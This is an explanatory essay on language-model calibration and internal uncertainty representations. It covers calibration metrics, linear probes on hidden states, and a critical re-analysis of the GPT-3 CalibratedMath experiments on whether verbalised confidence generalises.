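# Whether pretrained language models represent their own uncertainty, and whether this lets calibration generalise

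## Calibration, kinds of uncertainty and how internal states are read

If a language model has an internal measure of how likely its answer is to be right, that measure might explain an otherwise surprising result. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to attach a confidence to its answers on one kind of arithmetic question, and the confidences remained moderately accurate on other kinds. They proposed that GPT-3 already had "pre-trained latent representations that correlate with epistemic uncertainty over its answers", and that the training drew on these rather than creating an estimate of uncertainty from scratch.

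### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a raw score (a logit) for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A decoding procedure then picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. If the procedure always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding, or "temperature zero"), the same question gets the same answer every time.

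Between the input and these probabilities lies a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer computes a hidden state, which is a vector, or list of numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

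h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP, a small network, transforms the information at each position separately. Since each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, information can survive many layers without affecting the next token. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had recovered information from hidden states that the next-token predictions do not show, including the right answer to a question the model got wrong. "Latent" and "internal representation" both mean information that hidden states carry.

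Pretraining produces a base model by setting the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, so that it predicts the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as questions paired with answers and confidences. A distribution shift occurs when the test questions differ from the training questions in topic, format or difficulty. The GPT-3 result matters because the model remained partly calibrated under such a shift.

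### Scoring a confidence

Output confidence is computed from the probabilities that a model assigns to its own output tokens. Verbalised confidence is the confidence the model writes out as text, such as "61%" or "medium". Researchers can also compute a confidence from the model's hidden states. They score any of these by comparing it with the record of right and wrong answers.

The usual definition of calibration is older than deep learning and matches Dawid's 1982 account of a well-calibrated forecaster. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, restated it for neural networks. Writing c for the confidence, a model is perfectly calibrated if

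P(answer correct | c = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Of a hundred answers with confidence 0.8, eighty should be right. No finite test can check this at every value of p, so the common practice is to sort answers into bins of similar confidence and measure the gap in each bin. The weighted average of the gaps is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

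where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Zero is perfect.

Mean squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score, needs no bins. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It measures both calibration and how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

That second ability is discrimination, and AUROC measures only that. AUROC is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) states the convention that a tie counts as half. Random ranking gives an expected score of 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged but could make the ECE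 much worse.

A small example shows how far apart these measures can be. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. In one case it gives each right answer a confidence of 0.95 and each wrong answer 0.90. In another it gives all ten answers 0.60. With bins of width 0.1, the scores are:

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on six right answers, 0.90 on four wrong ones | 0.39 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
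| 0.60 on all ten answers | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

The 0.95/0.90 pattern ranks all 24 pairs correctly. Its calibration is dreadful, because answers with a stated 90% chance of being right are wrong every time. The uniform 0.60 is perfectly calibrated and gives no help at all in deciding which answers to trust, yet it has the better Brier score. There is an important asymmetry here. Anyone who knows the record can repair the 0.95/0.90 pattern by rewriting 0.95 as 1 and 0.90 as 0, whereas no rewriting of a constant will separate right from wrong. (The ECE is also somewhat arbitrary. Put all ten answers of the 0.95/0.90 case in a single wide bin and it drops from 0.39 to 0.33, with nothing about the model changed.)

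Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score makes the trade-off explicit. The score equals calibration error minus resolution, plus a constant that depends only on overall accuracy. Resolution grows as the confidences better separate easy cases from hard ones. The 0.95/0.90 pattern scores 0.3255 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.3255, and the uniform 0.60 scores 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24.

In practice, too, signals with similar calibration error can differ in resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared verbalised confidence, a measure based on behavioural consensus and a signal from the model's internals. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, which are not statistically distinguishable, but the consensus measure had more than double the resolution of the verbalised one. The pooled ECEs cover different questions for each signal,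 which weakens the comparison somewhat.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published AUROC figures and found that most fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. A model in this range can still have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones.

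### Uncertainty about what?

The hypothesis concerns epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more knowledge would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much is known, because several outcomes are possible. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the standard example of a fair coin, where no amount of extra training data or context lets a model predict the flip with better than 50% accuracy.

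The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss with better than 50% accuracy, so uncertainty about the same toss can be aleatoric in one analysis and epistemic in another. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes ignorance that no amount of data from the same source would remove, although a single observation from another source would. For example, a model trained only on text from before 2020 could not learn who won a 2024 election from more of that text, but it could from one later news report. These objections count against defining epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, but they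 are less of a problem for defining it as missing knowledge.

There is also a mathematical version of the split, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set out. Imagine many models, with different weights θ, that all fit the training data. For a question x and an outcome y,

H(average prediction) = average of H(p(y | x, θ)) + I(y; θ | x)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information I, which measures how much the models' predictions differ, is the epistemic part. On a coin toss, the models all predict 50/50, so the epistemic part is zero. On the birth year of an obscure painter, each might put nearly all its probability on a different year, so almost all the uncertainty is epistemic.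 But a deployed language model is one set of weights, so the epistemic term is zero by construction, and the formula counts even uncertainty due to ignorance as aleatoric. The model's output probabilities therefore do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

The distinction is easier to apply to a model's own answers. If a model using greedy decoding is asked for 952 − 55, it gives one fixed answer, and only 897 is correct. No chance is involved, so any uncertainty about whether the answer is correct is epistemic. If the model is instead asked for any prime number below 208, it might spread its probability thinly over dozens of primes, all of them correct. Its next-token probabilities would then look very uncertain, even though its answer would have a high chance of being correct.

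Wording produces the same effect. The probability a model assigns to an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question X and the tokens before it:

P(answer | X) = P(y₁ | X) · P(y₂ | X, y₁) · P(y₃ | X, y₁, y₂) · …

The probability a language model assigns to an answer is the probability of one exact string. If a model would certainly make a given claim but could phrase it in twenty equally likely ways, each phrasing gets 0.05. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about a man who had practised for his driving exam for months. The correct description, "devoted", received a probability of 0.04, while its paraphrase "dedicated" received 0.94. Jiang and colleagues addressed this by adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases. That works tolerably for short answers, but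 as Lin, Hilton and Evans observe, a complex claim can be phrased in too many ways to list. They wanted GPT-3 to express confidence in the claim itself, as a person does when saying that a vaccine is likely to work.

### Building a probe

Even if output probabilities mix different kinds of uncertainty, the hidden states might represent them separately. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the hidden states of a model whose weights stay frozen.

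Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a typical procedure to find a correctness direction. They gave a model thousands of questions and saved its hidden states at the last token of each question, before it had produced any of the answer. They then let it answer at temperature zero and marked each answer right or wrong against a key. This gave them a collection of pairs (h, y), where h is a hidden state and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The correctness direction is a direction in the space of hidden states that separates the states that preceded right answers from those that preceded wrong ones.

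One way to find it is logistic regression:

ŷ = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector w holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, w·h is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and σ maps w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)], summed over the examples. The output ŷ is an estimated probability that the answer is correct.

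Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a simpler method, the difference of means. Average the hidden states of the correctly answered questions to get μ_true, do the same for the others to get μ_false, and subtract:

w = μ_true − μ_false

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint of the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The score is a position along a line. It is not a probability, so AUROC applies to it directly and ECE does not. To turn it into a confidence takes a further step such as Platt scaling, which Guo and colleagues describe: fit two numbers, a and b, on answers with known outcomes and report σ(a·score + b). A rule that converts an internal signal into a confidence in this way is a readout. In the GPT-3 case the readout would be the model's own trained behaviour.

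The two methods can give different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains that if an unrelated feature of the text lies partly along the same direction as truth, logistic regression tilts w away from that feature to classify better. The tilted w may no longer be the direction in which the model stores truth.

A probe then has to be tested on questions it was not trained on, because with 4,096 adjustable weights it can fit a few hundred examples even if their labels are random. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies models that make several attempts at each problem, keeps all attempts at a problem on the same side of the split, so that the probe is never tested on a problem it was trained on. However, it reports the best layer's AUROC using the same scores that were used to choose the layer, which tends to inflate the result. Moreno Cencerrado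 and colleagues instead set aside 10,000 questions just for choosing the layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) credits Hewitt and Liang with a further check, which is to retrain the probe on randomised labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy reflects its capacity to memorise more than anything in the model.

### Decodable and used

A probe that passes such checks shows that correctness can be predicted from the hidden states, though they may not represent correctness itself. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that actually detects which word is present and infers the category from that. A correctness probe could similarly be detecting a question's topic, if the model is weak on that topic.

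A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers fit the probe after the model is trained, and the model's computation doesn't depend on it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), researchers trained models on data in which a linguistic property, such as the tense of the main verb, could not help with the task, and probes still recovered the property reliably.

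A direction that classifies well may still have little influence on what the model outputs. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on true and false statements about cities, then shifted a model's hidden states along each probe's direction while it judged statements about Spanish words. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model confidently treats a false statement as true). In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77, though both types of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were much closer, at 0.55 and 0.58 respectively.

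Evidence of use has to come from interventions like this one. A common variant removes the direction w from the hidden state,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and lets the model carry on from h′. If its behaviour changes, the information probably mattered, provided the removal did not damage something else along the way. If nothing changes, the matter is still open, because, as Barez and colleagues caution, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Applied to GPT-3, the test would be to delete the correctness direction and see whether the confidence it states stops tracking whether its answers are right.

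## The GPT-3 arithmetic experiments behind the hypothesis

Lin and colleagues did not run a deletion test of this kind on GPT-3. They argued for internal features mostly from the model's behaviour, citing how well its confidences held up on unfamiliar questions and how poorly some simpler explanations fitted the results.

### The questions and the labels

CalibratedMath, the test suite built for these experiments, has 21 arithmetic tasks. A program generates the questions, and each task has sub-tasks that differ in number of digits and number format ("1000" or "1,000").

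| Group | Use | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | Training | 7 | 109 | What is 109 − 3? |
| Multiply-divide | Testing | 8 | 71 | What is 515 mod 8? |
| Multi-answer | Testing | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100. |

Of the 109 training sub-tasks, 96 ask for the sum or difference of two numbers. The rest cover rounding, arithmetic sequences and three-number sums.

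The experiments used the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Smaller models got so few answers right that a confidence of 0% on every question would have been reasonably calibrated. GPT-3 answered the questions by greedy decoding before any confidence training, and those answers stayed fixed throughout because the aim was to improve only the confidences.

Fine-tuning needs a target confidence for each answer. To set it, Lin and colleagues drew 100 questions from each sub-task, measured the share that GPT-3 got right, and used that share as the label for all 100. This gave roughly 10,000 training examples. One example pairs the question 6 + 5 + 7 with GPT-3's wrong answer, 17, and a confidence of 36%. Three-number sums that GPT-3 got right had the same 36% label.

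In one version of the experiment, GPT-3 learned to output percentages. In another, it learned to output one of five words, each standing for a range of 20 percentage points and scored as the midpoint of that range. The words were the arbitrary names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", because they worked very slightly better than the obvious words, from "lowest" to "highest".

These labels don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a sub-task. A model that reproduced them perfectly would have learned only how hard each kind of question is for GPT-3. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that the labels could be poor. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence because GPT-3 usually fails at two-digit multiplication.

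They partly remedied this by stopping training early. Suppose GPT-3 gets one of two questions in a sub-task right, so both are labelled 50%. The ideal confidences would be 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one, but training would push both back towards 50%. They stopped after about 2,700 examples, when the squared error against individual right and wrong answers in the training set had stopped falling, although the fit to the labels was still improving.

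### Results on the new questions

GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training questions and 65% on the multi-answer questions. To be well calibrated on the multi-answer questions, it had to output much higher confidences than most of those in its training data.

Lin and colleagues compared the percentages with three alternatives. The "answer logit" is the normalised probability GPT-3 assigned to its own answer, with no extra training. For the "indirect logit", they fine-tuned GPT-3 to mark its answers true or false, using whether each answer was correct as the label, and took the probability of "True" as the confidence. The constant baseline gives every question the same confidence, set to the value that scored best on the training set. The calibration error below is similar to ECE and uses bins with equal numbers of answers. All scores are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

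| Method | Multi-answer: squared error | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: squared error | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised percentages | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

On multi-answer questions the verbalised percentages won clearly. The constant's scores help to show what the win consisted of. If a share a of the answers is right and all of them get confidence c, then

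squared error = a(1 − a) + (a − c)²

and the calibration error is |a − c|. The constant's scores on the two test sets fit a guess of about 26%, with GPT-3 right on about 57% of the multi-answer questions and 18% of the multiply-divide ones. Someone who knew the 57% beforehand and used it as a constant guess would have scored 24.4. GPT-3 scored 22.0 without that knowledge, so its confidences must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some degree.

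GPT-3's confidences also rose, as they should have. The average label in training was about 26%, but its average confidence was now at least 41%, since a calibration error of 16.4 means the average confidence was within 16.4 points of the accuracy. GPT-3 did generalise, but incompletely, because it remained underconfident. Lin and colleagues also observed that it seemed to output a percentage only if that exact number had appeared in training.

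On multiply-divide, however, the percentages only matched the constant in squared error (15.5 against 15.3) and had more than double its calibration error (19.0 against 8.5). Lin and colleagues pointed out that the constant does well on this set because the questions are only a little harder than the training questions. That doesn't explain why the trained model was badly calibrated. GPT-3's untrained answer probabilities had a squared error of 10.4, so information about correctness was available on these questions, but the verbalised percentages failed to convey it.

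The indirect logit did well where the percentages did badly, and badly where they did well. This is some evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which GPT-3 already has a single signal of correctness that any confidence training would find. If that were true, the indirect logit should have carried over to multi-answer questions. It had better labels, which marked each answer individually, and its design allowed for several correct answers. But its calibration error on those questions was worse than the constant baseline's. Lin and colleagues suspected overfitting, since their early-stopping rule did not work for this method.

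Lin and colleagues also swapped the training set, fine-tuning on multiply-divide and testing on the other two groups. On add-subtract questions, the percentages had a squared error of 17.0, better than the constant's 20.1 but worse than the untrained answer logit's 15.5. On multi-answer questions, their squared error was 36.3, against 40.1 for the constant, and their calibration error was 40.7, against 39.5. The words version did better there, with errors of 30.5 and 30.2 respectively. The paper described verbalised confidence as generalising "reasonably well" here, which is too generous because the percentages were off by 40 points on average. They attribute the errors to the training labels, since confidences above 50% barely occur for multiply-divide but are needed for most multi-answer tasks. Apparently GPT-3 could not produce confidence values that were nearly absent from its training,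 whatever internal signal it had.

### Copying the output probabilities

In slides for a talk on the work, Lin and colleagues flatly rejected the suggestion that GPT-3 had simply learned to write out the probability it already assigned to its answer. One of their reasons was that the percentages GPT-3 wrote did much better than the answer logit on multi-answer questions.

That comparison is unfair to answer probabilities, which are low whenever many answers are correct, as with the primes below 208. Newer models show the same effect. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while a confidence score computed from its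 token probabilities fell from 77.6 to 71.0. Confidence measured by asking for the probability that a given answer is true also fell, but by less, from 79.2 to 75.4. Multi-answer questions can therefore show that verbalised confidence avoids a known defect of answer probabilities. But beating the answer logit on these questions is little evidence about whether GPT-3 drew on those probabilities along with other information, such as the type of question.

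The answer logit was also used without any training, whereas the model was trained on thousands of examples to give percentages. A fairer comparison would have used answer probabilities recalibrated on the add-subtract questions, for example by Platt scaling.

The other reason came from multiply-divide. Lin and colleagues computed each method's squared error on every sub-task and found only a moderate correlation between the errors of the verbalised confidences and those of the answer logit. This is evidence against exact copying. But the correlation is between errors, not the confidences themselves, and a distorted copy of the logit's confidence could still have large errors on different sub-tasks. They concluded that GPT-3 "must be using more than just the information in the logits", which is plausible but stronger than these two results support. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) later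 reported similar evidence for other models in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They found that internal representations explained a substantial part of the variation in verbalised confidence beyond what token probabilities explained.

### Simple rules for difficulty

GPT-3 might instead have learned rules of thumb, such as low confidence for long numbers. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the add-subtract labels, using the number of digits, the operation and the number format as hand-made features. They also included a linear probe in the comparison, discussed below.

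The verbalised scores in this comparison differ from those in the main results (on multi-answer questions, for instance, 29.0 here and 22.0 there). The appendix lists both versions of the experiment and shows that the main results use percentages, while the comparison with rules and probe uses the five words. Taken together, the two versions give less clear-cut results than either does alone.

| Method | Multi-answer: squared error | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: squared error | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
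|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised percentages | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Verbalised words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Difficulty rules | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe on embeddings | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Both versions had lower squared error than the rules on both test sets. But the word version's squared error was only 0.7 lower on multi-answer questions, and the percentage version had a slightly higher calibration error than the rules on multiply-divide.

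The rules were also a weak baseline. On multiply-divide they did worse than the constant, likely because the operation was one of their features, and a regression trained on addition and subtraction could not learn a weight for multiplication or for prime numbers. GPT-3's pretraining had covered all of these operations. The model could have learned much more there about which questions are hard, including that naming a number smaller than 621 is easy, without any estimate of whether its own answer was right. The slides by Lin and colleagues make a suitably narrow claim about rules of thumb: "Not for heuristics we tested".

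### Features present before the training

Lin and colleagues favoured the remaining explanation, that GPT-3 already had relevant features and fine-tuning taught it to use them. They called these features latent because they were not "active" in pre-trained GPT-3, whose stated confidence was poorly calibrated. Their evidence came from a probe, a picture and a test with very few examples.

Lin and colleagues turned each question and GPT-3's answer into an embedding, a single vector that summarises the text, and trained a linear probe to predict from it whether the answer was correct. On multiply-divide the probe's squared error was 14.0, against 17.7 for the difficulty rules, 15.3 for the constant and 15.5 for the verbalised percentages. Lin and colleagues described the probe as worse than the fine-tuned model, but on this set that is true only of the version that expressed confidence in words.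 On multi-answer questions the probe's squared error of 31.2 was worse than the rules' 29.7, and its calibration error of 30.1 was hardly better than the constant's 31.1. The probe is therefore evidence of transfer to one test set, and it largely failed on the set where the fine-tuned model had its most impressive result. If the probe and the fine-tuned model relied on the same features, one would expect the probe to do well there too.

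A further problem is that Lin and colleagues took the vectors from a separate GPT-3 model, which OpenAI had tuned to measure similarity of meaning, rather than from the hidden states of the GPT-3 that answered the questions. In a post introducing the work, Lin, Hilton and Evans described the vectors more loosely as pre-trained GPT-3's embeddings. OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* (2022) called the embedding models "descendants of GPT-3".

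Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe the method behind such models in *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*. They took a pre-trained GPT model and trained it further on pairs of neighbouring passages from the internet, so that the embeddings of neighbours became more similar to each other than to those of other passages in the same batch. Each embedding is the last layer's hidden state at a marker that ends the text.

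Lin and colleagues expected that the original GPT-3 would have given similar results. This is plausible, because nothing in the extra training marks arithmetic as right or wrong, so it seems unlikely to have created a representation of correctness. But the extra training does train the model to place texts on the same subject close together, so it may have sharpened the differences between types of question. Because GPT-3's accuracy varied so much between sub-tasks, a probe that recognised only the type of question could still predict correctness fairly well.

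The same doubt applies to the visual evidence. Lin and colleagues projected the multiply-divide embeddings onto a plane, where right and wrong answers formed two reasonably distinct groups. They took this as a sign that the embedding already contained features relevant to calibration. But the projection was trained, and the groups moved apart during training, becoming reasonably separable after five passes through the data. Each embedding in the largest of Neelakantan and colleagues' models has 12,288 numbers, which gives a trained projection a lot of freedom to find a plane that separates the groups. The separation is therefore weak evidence unless the projection was trained on different questions from the ones it displays.

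The few-shot test is more persuasive. Without fine-tuning GPT-3, Lin and colleagues put 1 to 50 examples in the prompt, each with a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence, and then asked for a confidence on a test question. They drew new random examples for each test question, because with a fixed set GPT-3 tended to mimic the most recent one. They took the probability-weighted average of the five most probable confidence tokens. GPT-3 was visibly uncalibrated at first, began to improve at about 25 examples, and at 50 was nearly as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model on both test sets.

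Examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so GPT-3 could already compute whatever it used to tell likely successes from likely failures. Fifty examples also cannot cover even half of the 109 training sub-tasks, let alone the operations in the test sets. Lin and colleagues argued that with so few examples, it would be hard to learn new features that also work on other kinds of questions. This is a good argument that the features existed beforehand, but it doesn't show what they represent. GPT-3 could already represent the size of a number and the operation in a question, and fifty examples may be enough to link those to a confidence level.

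### The claims about epistemic uncertainty and honesty

Lin and colleagues stated the hypothesis more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract, they wrote that GPT-3's ability to generalise calibration "depends on" the latent representations. In the body, they called the evidence "tentative" and claimed that GPT-3 learns to use "features of inputs that it already possessed". On the slides, they answered "Maybe" to the question of whether the fine-tuned model uses features of the pre-trained one.

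What the model is said to represent also changes. Features of inputs may only be features of the questions, whereas the abstract refers to representations that correlate with epistemic uncertainty over GPT-3's answers. A representation of how hard a question looks would be enough for that correlation. The paper uses "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about a claim rather than its wording. It does not try to separate lack of knowledge from chance, and did not need to, because the arithmetic questions have fixed answers.

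Lin and colleagues cared whether GPT-3's confidences came from inside the model partly because of a broader interest in honesty. They defined an honest model as one that "can communicate everything it represents internally in natural language" and does not misrepresent its internal states. If GPT-3 had an internal uncertainty and learned to put it into words, that would be a small case of honesty. They granted that calibration alone does not prove honesty, because a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. They thought imitation was unlikely for GPT-3, though, because its abilities were so unlike a human's. It outperformed most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7. If it achieved good calibration on diverse questions, they wrote, "it seems unlikely that it dishonestly misrepresents its confidence".

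Besides imitating people, a model could become calibrated by learning how often it fails on each type of question, which would not require any internal uncertainty about the particular answer. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the model's internal confidence in each answer and comparing it with its stated confidence, which the GPT-3 experiments did not do. The argument also depends on the questions being diverse, but all of them were short arithmetic problems. Lin and colleagues noted that content and format "did not shift much" between training and testing, although GPT-3's accuracy did. They suggested further tests on history, biology, long-form answers and forecasting, and on models other than GPT-3.

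## Why a shared internal signal would let calibration carry over

A confidence learned on subtraction wouldn't necessarily be accurate for prime numbers, even if GPT-3 already had a measure of its own uncertainty. Lin and colleagues mostly left implicit why such a measure would make calibration generalise. A short derivation supplies the reasoning and shows how much must be assumed for the hypothesis to hold.

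### The derivation

Let s be a number that the model computes internally for each answer, such as the position of its hidden state along some direction. Confidence training on one set of questions, the source, teaches the model a readout g that turns s into a confidence. With enough examples, the readout with the lowest squared error is the share of answers that are right at each value of s:

g(s) = P_source(correct | s)

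Now give the model a new set of questions, the target, and suppose that s has the same relation to correctness there:

P_target(correct | s) = P_source(correct | s), for every s

Take all the target answers to which g gives some confidence p. Each has a value of s at which a share p of answers is right, so a share p of the whole group is right:

P_target(correct | g(s) = p) = p

This is the definition of perfect calibration. The argument doesn't depend on the topic or format of the questions, or on how often each value of s occurs. If high values are more common in the target, the average confidence rises by the right amount. However, the target's values of s must have occurred in training, because training does not determine g at values it did not include.

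Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, proved a version of this for classifiers in general. If a classifier's output has the same relation to the outcome in every domain, a single remapping calibrates it in all of them. Conversely, a classifier that is calibrated in every domain must have the same relation between output and outcome in each. In their example, a classifier gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness, but 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. They call a feature's link to the outcome spurious if it changes between domains like this.

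A surface rule such as "large integers are hard" is spurious in this sense. Suppose a model gets 90% of two-digit additions right but only 20% of five-digit ones. A readout based on the number of digits would assign 20% confidence when the model answers "Name any number smaller than 48,213", a question that is almost impossible to get wrong. It would also be too confident about 2 × 3 × 7, which was hard for GPT-3 even though each number has only one digit.

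Training on many kinds of question does not guarantee that calibration will carry over to new kinds. Wald and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, a linear classifier must ignore its unstable features if it is calibrated on enough sufficiently different domains (more than twice as many as there are unstable features). But GPT-3 is not a linear classifier. Its training set had 109 sub-tasks, and a lookup table of GPT-3's accuracy on each would be perfectly calibrated on all of them but would not help with a new one.

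### Four conditions

For the derivation to explain GPT-3's results, four things have to be true:

1. The model's hidden states carry s before any confidence training.
2. s concerns the model's own chance of being right.
3. s has the same form and the same meaning across different kinds of question.
4. Confidence training teaches the model to read s, not to apply a newly learned rule.

A model's confidence can be useful without reflecting anything about the model itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that giving lower confidence to questions that seem difficult may improve reliability "without reflecting any self-knowledge". In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested models that take images as well as text on different kinds of visual task, such as counting objects and reading charts. The average accuracy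 of the other models identified the harder of two kinds 94% of the time (with bigger gaps counting for more), compared with 52% for a model's own predictions. A signal of general difficulty would therefore often be enough for a useful confidence, but it would fail where a model is unusually strong or weak.

The signal can differ between subjects in form or in meaning. It differs in form if the model encodes its chance of being right along one direction for arithmetic and another for history. Because the readout works on the whole hidden state, not on s directly, a readout fitted to arithmetic will then miss the history signal, even though a new probe trained on history would find it. The signal differs in meaning if the direction is the same but a given position along it goes with 80% accuracy on arithmetic and 50% on history. A shared direction may be enough to rank the answers to new questions,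 but calibration also requires each position to correspond to the same accuracy across subjects.

A model can also contain s without its stated confidence depending on it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in the base model Qwen-2.5-7B, the direction that predicts accuracy and the direction that predicts stated confidence are nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity is below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction), which is about what two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have. Confidence training would have to make stated confidence depend on s.

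There is some reason to expect the model to rely on s. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which several visual features predicted the label equally well, and models favoured whichever had been easiest to decode linearly before training. If s is easy to decode, the model is more likely to rely on it, but the same is true of the operation and the number of digits, which are also easy to decode. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around an ability the model already has, and that this ability may exploit a spurious cue.

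This was a real danger for GPT-3 because all questions in a sub-task had the same training label. The type of question therefore predicted the label exactly, while a signal about the individual answer could predict it only roughly.

### When the new questions are easier

GPT-3's median accuracy rose from 21% to 65% on the multi-answer questions. Whether a readout stays calibrated after such a rise depends on what kind of quantity s is.

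Suppose first that s is a probability of being right, and that it takes only two values, 10% and 90%, both accurate on the source and target questions. If 14% of the source answers and 69% of the target answers have the higher value, accuracy is 21% on the source and 65% on the target. The readout is still perfectly calibrated, even though the mix of easy and hard questions has changed a great deal. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the usual name for this, covariate shift, in which the inputs change in frequency but the probability of each outcome given the input does not.

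Base models may have a signal of this kind. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) added up the probabilities of all responses with the same meaning and found that the totals were well calibrated when base models answered directly. But their theory requires the model to fit each set of test questions well separately, not only the pretraining data as a whole. Otherwise, overconfidence about history could cancel out underconfidence about arithmetic in the overall average. The formal remedy is multicalibration, or calibration within many overlapping groups. According to *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024), a predictor calibrated within a rich enough collection of groups remains calibrated under covariate shift.

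Now suppose that s is only evidence of being right, like the result of a medical test. What stays fixed is how common each value of s is among right answers and among wrong ones. The chance of being right then also depends on the base rate, which here is the model's overall accuracy. Bayes' theorem gives

odds(correct | s) = [P(s | correct) / P(s | wrong)] × odds(correct)

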